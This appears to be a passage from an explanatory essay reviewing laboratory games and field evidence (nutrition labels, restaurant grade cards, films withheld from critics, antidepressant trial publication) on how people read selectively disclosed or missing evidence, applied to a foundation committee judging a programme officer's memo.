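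Across 2,000 games, Hagenbach and Saucet found that receivers were less sceptical when the inference was unflattering than when the same inference concerned a meaningless rank. A flattering inference did not make them more sceptical, possibly because they had already reached the limit of their reasoning. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses in every version, so wishful thinking cost them money.

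The effect was also stronger when the conclusion was more unwelcome. Receivers made sceptical guesses less often when the implied rank was very low than when it was only slightly disappointing.

A later version of the paper offers two explanations. In one, the reader reaches the sceptical conclusion and then persuades himself not to believe it. In the other, as Hagenbach and Saucet describe it, he reasons in steps, and his wishes affect how many he takes. The difference would matter to a foundation that wanted to correct the problem, because a reminder of what silence means could help a reader who stopped reasoning early, but one who had already reached the sceptical conclusion wouldn't need it.

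Few memos concern the reader's own intelligence, so the effect on a committee could well be weaker. But the experiment suggests that a member who already likes the project is a poor choice for judging what the officer left out.

### What the receivers knew

Nearly all of these experiments are designed to make the inference from silence as easy as possible. The receiver knows that the sender has the information, that she could have disclosed it at no cost, and what the possible values are. If he still overestimates the value a silent sender is withholding, the reason can't be that he was unsure whether she had anything to hide. The games are good evidence about this inference because they remove the other reasons for silence.

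The reader of a memo faces less favourable conditions. Hagenbach and Saucet summarise earlier experiments by King and Wallin (1991) and Dickhaut and colleagues (2003) in which the sender sometimes had no information. Unraveling failed more often when the sender was less likely to be informed, as Dye's model predicts. In King and Wallin's other 1991 study, sellers could also disclose a range of values. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet report that sellers departed from full disclosure as they gained more options that buyers didn't know about, and that buyers were then not sceptical enough.

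Players in the five-number game don't have to notice an omission themselves, because a blank appears where the number would have been, whereas a memo that omits the figures on staff turnover shows no such gap. The players were mostly undergraduates, who earned $26.60 on average in the main sessions run by Jin and colleagues. People with more at stake might think harder, but they might also want a particular answer more strongly. The tenfold increase in pay gives little reason to expect that money alone would fix the problem.

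### Hiding one attribute of two

A rationale usually covers several attributes of its subject, and the writer can disclose only some of them. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, studied the smallest such case, with two attributes. Half of their 120 participants played with one number from 1 to 5. For the other half, each sender had two independent numbers and could show both, either one or neither. The receiver guessed each number, and the computer randomly picked one of the two guesses to determine both players' pay. Participants kept the same role throughout and got no feedback.

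In theory, a sender who shows only one number must be hiding a 1. Farina and Leccese also expected the second number to help receivers, because a 5 next to "No message" should make it clear that the sender chooses what to show.

| | One number | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Senders show a 1 | 6% | 16% |
| Senders show a 2 | 29% | 51% |
| Senders show a 3 | 73% | 77% |
| Senders show a 4 | 92% | 91% |
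| Senders show a 5 | 95% | 93% |
| Average number that senders hid | 1.79 | 1.87 |
| Average guess about a hidden number | 2.25 | 2.58 |

Senders with two numbers were more open about the bad ones. They disclosed everything less often, in 47% of rounds compared with 57%, but partly because this now meant showing two numbers. In 37% of rounds they showed one number and hid the other. In 87% of those cases, the hidden number was no higher than the one shown. About half the time, the hidden number was higher than 1, which the theory rules out.

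Senders disclosed more because they expected receivers to be sceptical about silence. When Farina and Leccese paid senders to predict receivers' guesses, they predicted 1.97 if they hid both numbers and 1.75 if they hid only one. In Sheth's experiment, by contrast, senders facing a rival did not expect receivers to be any more sceptical about silence, and disclosed more because they wanted to be chosen.

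The expected trouble did not occur. Receivers guessed about 2.6 whether the sender had hidden one number or both. They even thought it fairly likely that the hidden number was better than the one shown. On the scale used earlier, their guesses were 63% of the way from the correct figure to 3, compared with 38% in the one-number game. Receivers apparently judged the two numbers separately, although the same sender had decided which to show.

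Farina and Leccese asked receivers directly how likely each hidden number was, and paid them for accuracy, so they didn't have to infer beliefs through Bayes' theorem. In the two-number game, receivers expected a hidden number of about 2.4 on average. That is about half a point too high, and it accounts for most of the overestimate in their guesses. The rest arose between the belief and the guess, perhaps partly because receivers had to guess in whole numbers. (The comparison is rough, since the belief questions covered only the last 20 of the 50 rounds.)

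For the foundation, the closest parallel is a memo that reports an excellent reading gain but omits the mathematics score. The committee should take the omission as a bad sign, since the officer has shown that she reports good scores when she has them. The receivers in this experiment would probably have guessed that the mathematics score was only a little below average.

The senders' extra openness came from overestimating how suspicious receivers were. Senders with two numbers showed a 2 about half the time, even though receivers would have guessed about 2.6 if it had been hidden. Had the senders known how receivers guessed, they would have had a reason to hide more.

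## Laboratory games in which senders choose the evidence

Receivers in the two-number game saw the words "No message" where a number was missing, but receivers of a memo with all three slots filled can't see that anything was left out. Farina and colleagues studied this second case with the urn game described earlier, in which an A is the best sign of a red urn.

The sender knows the urn's colour and can show the receiver up to K of her N balls. The receiver then states how likely it is, from 0 to 1, that the urn is red. The sender earns more when this figure is higher, and the receiver has a better chance of a prize when it is more accurate. K was 1 or 3, and N was equal to K, 10 or 50, which made six versions of the game. The players were 414 students at Columbia and New York University, who each played one version for 30 rounds in a fixed role with changing partners. After every round,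 both players saw the urn's colour and all N balls.

Every player knew N and K, because Farina and colleagues wanted to rule out mistakes caused by receivers misjudging how much the sender had to choose from. This makes the game an easier test for receivers than a real memo. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, when players had had time to learn.

### What senders show

To compare pages of different lengths, Farina and colleagues calculated each page's average grade, counting an A as 4, a B as 3, a C as 2, and a D or an empty slot as 1. A sender who filled her slots at random would average 2.50.

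| | N = K | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slot: share of slots filled | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| One slot: average grade (predicted) | 2.31 (2.57) | 3.63 (3.83) | 3.61 (4.00) |
| Three slots: share of slots filled | 63% | 95% | 97% |
| Three slots: average grade (predicted) | 2.27 (2.52) | 3.24 (3.52) | 3.54 (3.98) |

When senders could show every ball they had, they left more than a third of the slots empty. Theory allows some empty slots, because a sceptical receiver treats an empty slot as a D, but at most 22% with one slot and 27% with three. Senders with ten or fifty balls had enough good ones to fill the slots, so they selected which to show and hardly ever left a slot empty.

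Most senders chose pages largely as theory predicts. In the last 15 rounds, 24% of senders showed the best available page every time, and 56% did so in at least 12 rounds.

### Senders who hold back

With fifty balls and three slots, even a sender with a yellow urn has three As to show about 89% of the time. The average grade was 3.54, so some senders must have had As that they didn't show.

Farina and colleagues sorted senders by how far the balls they showed fell short of the best available, separately for red and yellow urns. In every version, the largest group showed close to their best balls whatever the urn's colour. A smaller group did this only when the urn was red, and often showed their worst balls when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse" because they seemed unwilling to make a yellow urn look red, even though any ball they showed would have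 been genuine.

In the versions with three slots, this group made up 9% of senders when N was 10 and 17% when it was 50. With fifty balls, they earned an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who always showed their best. The difference was worth about 17 cents at the experiment's exchange rate. An officer whose job depends on getting projects funded would lose far more by showing the same restraint, so it may be rarer among such officers than among the students.

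Because of these senders, a page of As gives the receiver more information than theory predicts. Farina and colleagues measured this by the correlation between the urn's colour and the guesses of an ideal receiver who knew how senders in each version of the game actually behaved. With one slot and fifty balls, the predicted correlation was 0.06, but the actual correlation was 0.38 because some senders with yellow urns didn't show an A.

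This may help reconcile two sets of earlier experiments. In cheap-talk experiments, senders usually convey more than theory predicts, and in disclosure experiments they convey less. But the theory for most disclosure experiments predicts that senders reveal everything, so senders could not have conveyed more than predicted. In the urn game, theory never predicts that the receiver learns everything, and senders convey sometimes more than predicted and sometimes less.

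### How receivers read a full page

Receivers who saw a single A guessed 0.82 on average when the sender had only one ball, and 0.64 when she had fifty. The correct guess is 0.82 for a random draw, and would be 0.50 with fifty balls if every sender with an A showed it. Receivers understood that a sender with fifty balls had chosen her A, but they didn't discount it enough.

A group in which 44% of receivers naively guessed 0.82 and the rest guessed 0.50 would also average 0.64. That share is close to the result for silence in the five-number game, where guesses without feedback were about 40% of the way from the correct figure to the naive one. The share of naive receivers is probably somewhat lower than 44%, because the deception-averse senders raise the correct answer above 0.50.

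The correction was similarly incomplete across other pages. For a page with a given average grade, moving from N = K to N = 50 should have lowered guesses by 26 percentage points with one slot and by 43 with three. Receivers lowered them by 17 and 28 points, about two thirds as much. Three good balls out of ten are also less selected than one good ball out of ten, so for the same average grade, guesses should have been 18 points higher with three balls than with one. They were only about 8 points higher.

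The next table shows how many percentage points receivers' guesses were above the best guess they could have made, given how senders in that version actually behaved.

| What the receiver saw | One slot | Three slots |
|---|---|---|
| Full page, N = K (nothing left out) | 5 | −3 |
| Empty page, N = K | 10 | 15 |
| Full page, N = 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Full page, N = 50 | 10 | 11 |

(The −3 and the 5 in the last column are not statistically distinguishable from zero.)

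Farina and colleagues conclude that receivers make errors of similar size with concealed and selected evidence. The one clear exception is the version with three slots and ten balls, where receivers read a full page fairly well. In their account, selection does more harm overall because it is more common. When there are many more balls (N) than slots (K), nearly every page is selected, whereas in the versions without selection, receivers found about a third of the slots empty.

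That conclusion is firmer for one slot than for three. In the version with three slots and three balls, 71% of pages had at least one gap, so senders often concealed evidence. Across all pages in that version, receivers guessed about 5 points too high, and they did no worse when the sender had ten balls. The extra error from ten balls appeared only after adjusting for the quality of the pages, because receivers misread good pages less than poor ones and senders with ten balls produced more good pages. With fifty balls, the average error rose to 12 points even without the adjustment.

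The simple assumption that a fixed share of receivers are naive, in the sense used earlier, accounts for the general pattern. Farina and colleagues show that a model with such receivers produces errors that vary across the six versions much as the real ones did, without separate explanations for selection and silence.

### How much information gets through

Another measure is the correlation between the actual receivers' guesses and the colour of the urn. It would be 1 if the receivers always knew the colour, and 0 if they learned nothing from the pages.

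| | Theory | Ideal receiver, actual pages | Actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slot, 1 ball | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| One slot, 10 balls | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| One slot, 50 balls | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Three slots, 3 balls | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Three slots, 10 balls | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Three slots, 50 balls | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

(The theoretical figures differ slightly from those given earlier because these are for the balls that the computer actually drew.)

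With three slots, the revelation effect should help receivers when the sender's pool grows from three balls to ten. The senders' pages did become more informative, with the ideal receiver's figure rising from 0.73 to 0.82. The actual receivers' figure rose only from 0.59 to 0.62, a difference that could be chance. The argument that selection can help readers depends on their drawing a hard inference from a mediocre page, and these readers mostly failed to do so.

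When the pool grew to fifty balls, their figure fell to 0.15. With one slot and fifty balls, however, receivers learned far more than theory predicts (0.23 instead of 0.06) because some senders held back.

The main conclusions don't depend on this urn. Farina and colleagues also report a version with more than two possible states and only two kinds of signal, and its results were very similar where the two designs can be compared. Ispano's *Selective disclosure*, a separate project that later became part of the same article, also found that senders disclosed selectively but imperfectly, withholding some favourable evidence.

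### Chosen evidence and random evidence

A larger pool of evidence gives the sender more to choose from and makes the receiver's calculation harder. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) kept the amount of evidence fixed and varied only whether the sender knew anything beforehand.

In one laboratory game, a project consists of two bins. Each holds 50 balls of a single colour, which is red or blue with equal probability, and the project is worth one point for every red ball. A researcher opens one bin. An evaluator sees the colour inside and decides whether to implement the project, which costs him 10, 40 or 70 points. For the first 30 rounds, the researcher chooses without knowing either colour. For the next 30, she secretly learns the colour of one bin before she chooses. Her best strategy is to open that bin if it is red and the other one if it is blue. Participants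 in the researcher role did this 84% of the time, and a third of them did it in every round.

When the researcher picks blindly, a project is worth 75 points on average after a red bin and 25 after a blue one. When she knows one colour and follows the rule, she shows a blue bin only if both bins are blue, and the project is then worth nothing. She shows a red bin in the other three of the four equally likely cases, where the project is worth 67 points on average.

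An evaluator might implement a poor project because he feels generous towards the researcher or doubts that she is following the rule. Degan and colleagues therefore paired 18 evaluators with a computer that always followed the rule. After a blue bin, these evaluators still paid 10 points for a worthless project 37% of the time. They had made the same purchase 88% of the time in the blind rounds, when it was a good one, so they did react strongly to the change.

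(Evaluators who played with human researchers paid 10 points after a blue bin 43% of the time. This wasn't necessarily a mistake. Since researchers broke the rule in 16% of rounds, a project with a blue bin was worth about 12 points on average.)

The evidence after a red bin is weaker. At a cost of 70, evaluators should accept when the pick is blind and refuse when it isn't, but they accepted 46% of the time with a computer that knew one colour. This mistake lowered their payoff by only about 3 points on average, so they had little reason to avoid it. The experiment was also small, with only one session using the computer. The blind rounds always came first, so practice may have affected the comparison.

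Selection can still benefit an evaluator who isn't very sceptical. Suppose implementation costs 40. A blind pick shows blue for half of the projects with one red bin, and the evaluator rejects these even though they are worth 50. A researcher who knows one colour and follows the rule always shows red for projects with one red bin, so the evaluator accepts them all. His expected gain rises from 17.5 points a round to 20, whether he is naive or sceptical, because either type accepts after red and rejects after blue. At a cost of 70, selection would turn a naive evaluator's expected gain of 2.5 points a round into a loss of 2.5, while a sceptical one would refuse every project and break even.

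The published version, *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023), reports that evaluators don't allow enough for the researcher's choice of evidence but, as theory predicts, may still benefit from it. Theory also predicts that being able to choose sometimes hurts researchers, because evaluators grow suspicious of good results. In some of these cases, it didn't hurt the researchers in the experiment, which is consistent with evaluators not being suspicious enough.

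Brown and Fragiadakis (2019) also compared strategically selected evidence with randomly selected evidence, in *Benign vs. Self-Serving Information Reduction*. Most research on selection neglect has instead studied decisions with no strategic sender. Farina and colleagues cite Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) as an example. A naive reader treats the evidence he sees as all there is. The session with the computer suggests that he makes this error even without a strategic sender, but a sender who expects the error can exploit it.

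### Rules for the sender

A rule that officers must fill every slot can do little about selection, and Farina and colleagues found that such a rule would help little even where senders leave slots empty. They simulated forcing senders to show the ball in the version with one slot and one ball. The correlation between colour and guess stayed at 0.32 if receivers kept guessing as before, and rose to 0.34 if their guesses became right on average.

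The gain from compulsory disclosure is small because an empty slot can be informative. A deception-averse sender with a yellow urn and an A leaves the slot empty, but the rule would force her to show the misleading A. With three slots and three balls, the rule would slightly reduce what an ideal receiver could learn, from 0.73 to about 0.69. It would do even worse if more senders were deception averse.

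Giving senders more slots is a better remedy. When senders had ten balls, going from one slot to three raised the actual receivers' correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. Farina and colleagues say that theory and experiment both show that adding slots always helps. That claim is too strong for a pool of fifty balls, where the actual receivers' correlation was 0.23 with one slot and 0.15 with three, a drop that could be due to chance but is not a benefit.

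More room on the form also doesn't help if committee members won't read a longer one. The foundation could then ask for a summary of the whole file in a fixed format, much as food labels summarize nutritional data and credit ratings summarize a company's accounts. A summary loses detail, and someone has to check it against the file.

Prescribing which findings a memo must report, the remedy discussed earlier, shrinks the pool the sender can choose from. In Farina and colleagues' results, whether this helps depends on the pool's original size. With three slots, cutting the pool from fifty balls to ten raises the actual receivers' correlation from 0.15 to 0.62. Cutting it further, from ten to three, lowers that correlation slightly, to 0.59, and reduces how much an ideal receiver could learn, from 0.82 to 0.73. The foundation would need to know roughly how large its officers' files are before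 it could tell whether a prescribed list would improve their memos.

To enforce a ban on selection, an auditor would have to examine how the officer chose her findings, or compare many of her memos with the files they draw on. A single flattering memo does not prove selection, because an honest officer's file is sometimes flattering too.

An opponent might do more than any of these rules, for the reasons given earlier. Farina and colleagues mention an experiment by Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2023) on how competition among senders affects which evidence they disclose, but competing senders do not always oppose each other.

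### Letting the receiver pick

The committee could also choose what to look at itself. Burdea and colleagues tested this with the two-card game described earlier, in which a good hand totals at least 11. The sender claims a value for each card, and the receiver sees one card before deciding. The sender chose that card in half of the sessions, and the receiver chose it in the other half. The experiment had 192 players, and the computer dealt the same hands in both kinds of session.

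In theory, the receiver can do equally well either way by accepting only hands with a 7 or more.

Senders understood immediately which card to show. When they claimed the hand was good and its cards differed, they showed the higher one 96% of the time. Receivers who could choose which claim to check chose the higher one only 65% of the time, which is closer to picking at random than to always checking the higher claim. None of them chose it in every round.

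| Share of hands accepted | Sender chooses the card | Receiver chooses the card |
|---|---|---|
| Bad hand with a 7 or more | 68% | 44% |
| Bad hand without a 7 or more | 14% | 23% |
| Good hand with a 7 or more | 87% | 88% |
| Good hand without a 7 or more | 43% | 69% |

The random checks caught many senders who had paired one strong card with a false claim about the other. But receivers who confirmed a middling card often accepted the hand, which was sometimes a bad one. These effects nearly cancelled out. Receivers made the right decision 77% of the time when senders chose the card and 78% when receivers chose it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

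Receivers could have done better in both games with the information they had. Senders with bad hands often told the smallest lie that would make the hand seem good. In the sessions where receivers chose, only 27% of hands with a claimed total of exactly 11 were good, compared with about 65% of those with a higher claimed total. A receiver who knew this would have been suspicious of a claim that only just met the standard. But after controlling for the card receivers saw and the claims they heard, Burdea and colleagues found that receivers in these sessions were no more likely to accept good hands than bad ones.

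A simple rule would have given receivers nearly all of the possible improvement. They would accept only if the claimed total was at least 11 and the card they saw was a 7 or higher. When receivers chose the card, they would check the one with the higher claimed value and also require that claim to be true. With this rule, they would have been right 82% of the time when senders chose the card and 85% when receivers chose it. In this game, receivers had much more to gain from a better rule for accepting hands than from choosing which card they saw.

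## Market records and published trials

An experimenter can compare a receiver's guess with the number the sender hid, but outsiders in a market rarely learn what a silent seller was hiding. They find out only if a law later forces the seller to disclose it, or if an inspector or critic reveals it.

American salad dressing manufacturers could choose whether to print a nutrition label until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made labels compulsory. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used label information and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Before the law, every low-fat dressing carried a label, while most of the fattier ones did not. This fits the first steps of unraveling, but the unlabelled dressings still differed widely in fat, so the process had stopped early. Once the law required labels, sales of the fattiest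 dressings fell significantly.

That fall could have happened whether shoppers had been naive or sceptical. If labels cost a little to print, some manufacturers might have stayed silent for that reason, and sceptical shoppers would have treated every unlabelled bottle as average for the unlabelled group. Compulsory labels would then reduce sales of the fattiest dressings in the group and raise sales of the leanest. Naive shoppers would have overrated the whole group, so its total sales would fall once labels became compulsory. Mathios describes disclosure in this market as cheap, which counts against the explanation based on printing costs. Some shoppers may also have ignored fat content until it appeared on every bottle.

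### Restaurant grade cards

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. From January 1998, the county gave every restaurant a card after its next inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, but others took months to do so, and until then owners there could choose not to display it. Because these owners already had the card, the cost of disclosure can't explain why some didn't display it.

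Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection scores with quarterly sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before grade cards were introduced, changes in a restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised revenue by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and lowered it by 1% at C restaurants. Where display was voluntary, revenue at A restaurants rose by only 3.3%, and the changes at B and C restaurants were not statistically distinguishable from that increase. A restaurant with a B apparently lost little if it was allowed to hide the card.

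Jin and Leslie suggest that news reports had misled customers by stressing that display was compulsory. Customers may have assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. This is Dye's problem, except that the reader is wrong about how often the sender holds evidence. Even a sceptical customer who believed this would not hold a missing card against the restaurant. But the explanation is partly conjecture, because the inspection and tax records don't show which restaurants displayed their cards or what customers thought.

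Hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points where displaying the grade card was compulsory and by 3.3 where it was voluntary. The similarity might mean that voluntary disclosure worked almost as well, but owners may have been preparing for display to become compulsory. Jin and Leslie therefore don't treat it as strong evidence for or against unraveling. Some of the increase probably came from lenient inspectors, since scores began to cluster at exactly 90, the lowest A. This made an A slightly easier to get, although customers could still trust that the card was genuine.

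The study became famous for a different result, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result doesn't hold up. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, and admissions were already falling from that peak. The original method also showed an apparent benefit in Southern California counties that hadn't changed their restaurant grading. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their conclusion but report that the decline is insignificant when they compare Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which are the ones relevant to how customers interpret non-disclosure.

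### Films without reviews

Film studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they withhold it. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them. When critics reviewed these films after they opened, the average score was 30 out of 100, and none reached 67.

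If filmgoers drew the right inference from missing reviews, withheld films as a group would earn about as much as reviewed films of the same quality. This comparison tests for naivety more directly than the fall in sales of the fattiest dressings does. Brown and colleagues controlled for critics' and fans' ratings, budget, advertising, number of cinemas, genre and other differences. Their estimates imply that a withheld film earned about 23% more than a similar reviewed film on its opening weekend, and 34% more over its whole American run. Their companion paper, *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012), reports a premium of 10% to 30%.

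The premium comes mainly from the later years. The opening-weekend premium was 35% in 2006–2009 but 6% in 2000–2005, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Brown and colleagues compared withheld films only with films that studios had been similarly likely to withhold, the estimate for the whole decade rose to between a third and a half. The same comparison gave a slightly negative and statistically insignificant estimate for the early years.

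Studios choose which films to withhold, so the premium could reflect something else about those films. For example, a bad film with an excellent trailer might do well without reviews. Brown and colleagues reasoned that studios would spend heavily to advertise such a film, but found that the premium was smaller for films with unusually large marketing budgets. This is only indirect evidence against this explanation, because a film can have a good trailer without a large marketing budget.

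The timing of the premium is more persuasive. It was weaker in foreign markets, especially Mexico, where films often opened after the American reviews appeared. An early version of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, found a 15% premium in American cinemas and none abroad or in DVD sales. If people had simply liked these films more than critics did, the premium should have persisted in those markets. Fans also rated withheld films about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than comparable reviewed films, as they would if some had bought tickets expecting something better.

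Filmgoers may not have noticed that the reviews were missing. Brown and colleagues accept that many probably didn't know, but argue that inattention is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. On opening night, a person who hasn't noticed the missing reviews behaves like one who notices and infers nothing. A line in the advertisement saying "not shown to critics" would help only the person who hadn't noticed.

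Studios made surprisingly little use of this opportunity, withholding only about one film in nine. If every filmgoer had assumed that a film without reviews was of average quality, studios would have gained by withholding every below-average film, or about half of the total. The share withheld rose from 6% in 2000–2005 to 18% in 2006–2009, perhaps because studios noticed that withheld films were doing well. In the early years, they may have overestimated how suspicious their audience would be, like the senders with two numbers in the laboratory.

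Ticket sales don't show what the audience believed. Somebody may buy a ticket because he overrates the film, because he likes bad horror films, or because nothing else is showing. Laboratory researchers could ask receivers what they believed, but researchers using these market records had to infer beliefs from purchases. The market data have the advantage that buyers were spending their own money and nobody had told them they were playing a disclosure game.

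### Antidepressant trials in print and on file

A clinical trial report is closer to the programme officer's memo, because it uses checkable results to support a conclusion. A doctor can read every article about a drug without knowing how many trials the company ran. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, does know, because companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use in an application, specify the methods in advance, and report the results obtained with those methods.

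*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) did the same for four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013. The effect size in the table is the difference in average score between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

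| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, in the FDA's judgment | 38 | 15 |
| Positive trials that journals reported as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Other trials that journals reported as not positive | 3 | 7 |
| Other trials that looked positive in print | 11 | 2 |
| Other trials that never appeared | 22 | 6 |
| Effect size, FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
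| Effect size, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The follow-up counts 4 of 37 older trials as openly negative or questionable, where the 2008 article had 3 of 36.)

For the older drugs, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials, published and unpublished, to be positive. The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's figures, but by less than a doctor would have concluded from the journals. The average effect was 32% larger in the journals, and the difference ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

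Two kinds of omission produced this inflation. The first was leaving out whole trials. In the FDA's figures, published trials had an average effect of 0.37, compared with 0.15 for unpublished ones. Missing trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap between 0.31 and 0.41.

The other 0.04 came from selection within trials. A trial measures several outcomes, but an article usually has one headline result. In 11 articles, the outcome the company had specified in advance showed no significant benefit, so the article led with a more favourable one. Nine of the 11 left out the specified outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence. A reader who checked the headline figure could not have known that it had replaced another.

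Across both groups of drugs, 29 trials never appeared in a journal, and 28 of them were not positive. A doctor who knew of a trial but couldn't find it in print should therefore have assumed that it had failed.

It was hard to know that the trial existed. Researchers often look for missing trials with a funnel plot, a chart of each trial's result against its precision, which tends to be lopsided if small trials with poor results are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* drew these plots for the 12 older drugs. The share of unpublished trials ranged from none for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion, but the plots showed no visible sign of missing trials for any drug.

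Published trials weren't always reported plainly either. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 antidepressant trials, including the 74 older ones. The FDA considered 52 of them negative or questionable. Journals published 25 of these, but ten looked positive in print, and another five had abstracts that concluded the treatment was effective. A busy reader would therefore have recognised only ten of the 52 as failures.

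Biased reporting also affects treatments other than antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a 2010 review, found examples for about 50 treatments across 40 medical conditions.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Either way, readers should discount the published record. Their comparison measures how far the articles would have misled a doctor who took them at face value. It does not measure how doctors actually read them, and some doctors may have been more sceptical.

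### What a register reveals

A trial register shows how many trials the published ones were drawn from. If a company has registered seven trials of a drug and published two, a reader can see that five are unpublished and ask what happened to them. If the register also records each trial's main outcome in advance, the reader can check whether the article reports the outcome the researchers originally chose.

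The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of results. Reporting then improved. Among trials that were not positive, the share reported openly rose from 11% for the older antidepressants to 47% for the newer ones. Inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. As a share of the true effect, which was smaller for the newer drugs, it fell from 32% to about 21%. The inflation disappears if the comparison includes only doses that the FDA clearly approved, but this restriction favours the doses that had done well.

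The follow-up's list of trials gives a more direct hint that registration matters. Of the 15 newer trials that were not positive, eight have a registry number. All eight were published, six with the disappointing result reported openly. Only one of the seven without a number was published. However, five of those seven tested the same drug, vilazodone, and unregistered trials may simply be older.

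Vilazodone also shows how an incomplete register can mislead. The FDA's file held seven trials, two positive and five not. Only the two positive trials had registry numbers and were published in journals, so comparing the journals with the register would not have revealed the other five.

Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement, but note that lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have produced much of it without them. Other studies they cite found less publication bias among heart and diabetes drugs approved after the 2007 law. In trials of depression treatments, proper registration and reporting had become more common but were still very rare. Enforcement was also weak. By the time of the follow-up, the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected, and many journals still published trials that researchers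 had registered late or not at all.

Better reporting doesn't show that readers use the registers. Companies may publish more because journals and the law require it, even if few doctors look up trials. The FDA had a list of the older antidepressant trials all along, but for eight of the 12 drugs, Turner's team had to rely on paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. A reader who looks up the number of trials must still correct for it, which the students in the urn game did only in part.

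A format called Registered Reports requires less work from the reader. A journal reviews the question and methods before the study begins, and provisionally decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. This gives the journal less opportunity to select favourable findings and the researchers less reason to withhold disappointing ones. According to the follow-up, more than 300 journals had adopted or offered the format by late 2021, but the major medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

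## How people read one-sided prose

Players in the disclosure games knew what the sender wanted and what she could have shown. Readers of a memo, a reference or a newspaper column usually know less about both. Psychologists have tested how people read such texts. In the easiest case for readers, they were told that they were seeing only one side.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students six short legal disputes based on real cases. In one, union official David Thornton visited a drugstore to talk to members on the shop floor, as he had done for three years. The manager told him to meet them in a back room during their breaks, and had him arrested for trespassing when he objected. Thornton sued for false arrest. His side argued that the store never meant to prosecute, only to intimidate him. The store's side argued that the union contract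 entitled it to keep such meetings off the floor.

Every student read a background paragraph containing all the facts. Some then read one side's arguments, and others read both sides'. They all guessed how many of 20 other students, who had all read both sides, had found for the plaintiff. Brenner and colleagues repeatedly reminded the one-sided readers that these 20 "jurors" had seen more than they had. The researchers also kept the arguments predictable, so a reader could work out most of the missing side's arguments from the background.

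| Average guess of votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Read plaintiff only | Read both sides | Read defendant only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written arguments (137 students) | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Filmed arguments (203 students) | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

In the filmed version, actors played the lawyers and spoke for nearly four minutes each on two of the cases. The gap between the two kinds of one-sided reader grew from about three votes to about five.

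The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Those who got only one side should have given wider ranges than those who got both, because they were unsure of the other side's arguments as well as the jurors' votes. Their ranges were slightly narrower, at 10.4 votes compared with 11.1 for written arguments, and 7.9 compared with 8.6 for films. Brenner and colleagues think this is because one side's account is coherent, and people are more confident when everything they have read points the same way.

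People who read only one side were sometimes as accurate as those who read both. With written arguments, students who read both sides missed the true share of votes by 18 percentage points on average. Those who read only the defendant's side also missed by 18, while those who read only the plaintiff's side missed by 22. The defendant-side readers probably did as well by luck, because students who read both sides overestimated support for plaintiffs, and the defendant's arguments happened to offset that.

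Readers who see only one side of a case may reasonably move a little towards it if its arguments are stronger than they expected. A further experiment suggests that most of the movement happened because readers didn't consider the other side. Brenner and colleagues gave 149 students one side of each of two cases, and asked half of them to say, before guessing, whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger. This question reduced the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students who answered it expected the unseen side to be only slightly weaker, so they didn't have a low opinion of it. Most of these students also said they would be more confident if they had seen both sides, the opposite of how students in the earlier experiments had behaved.

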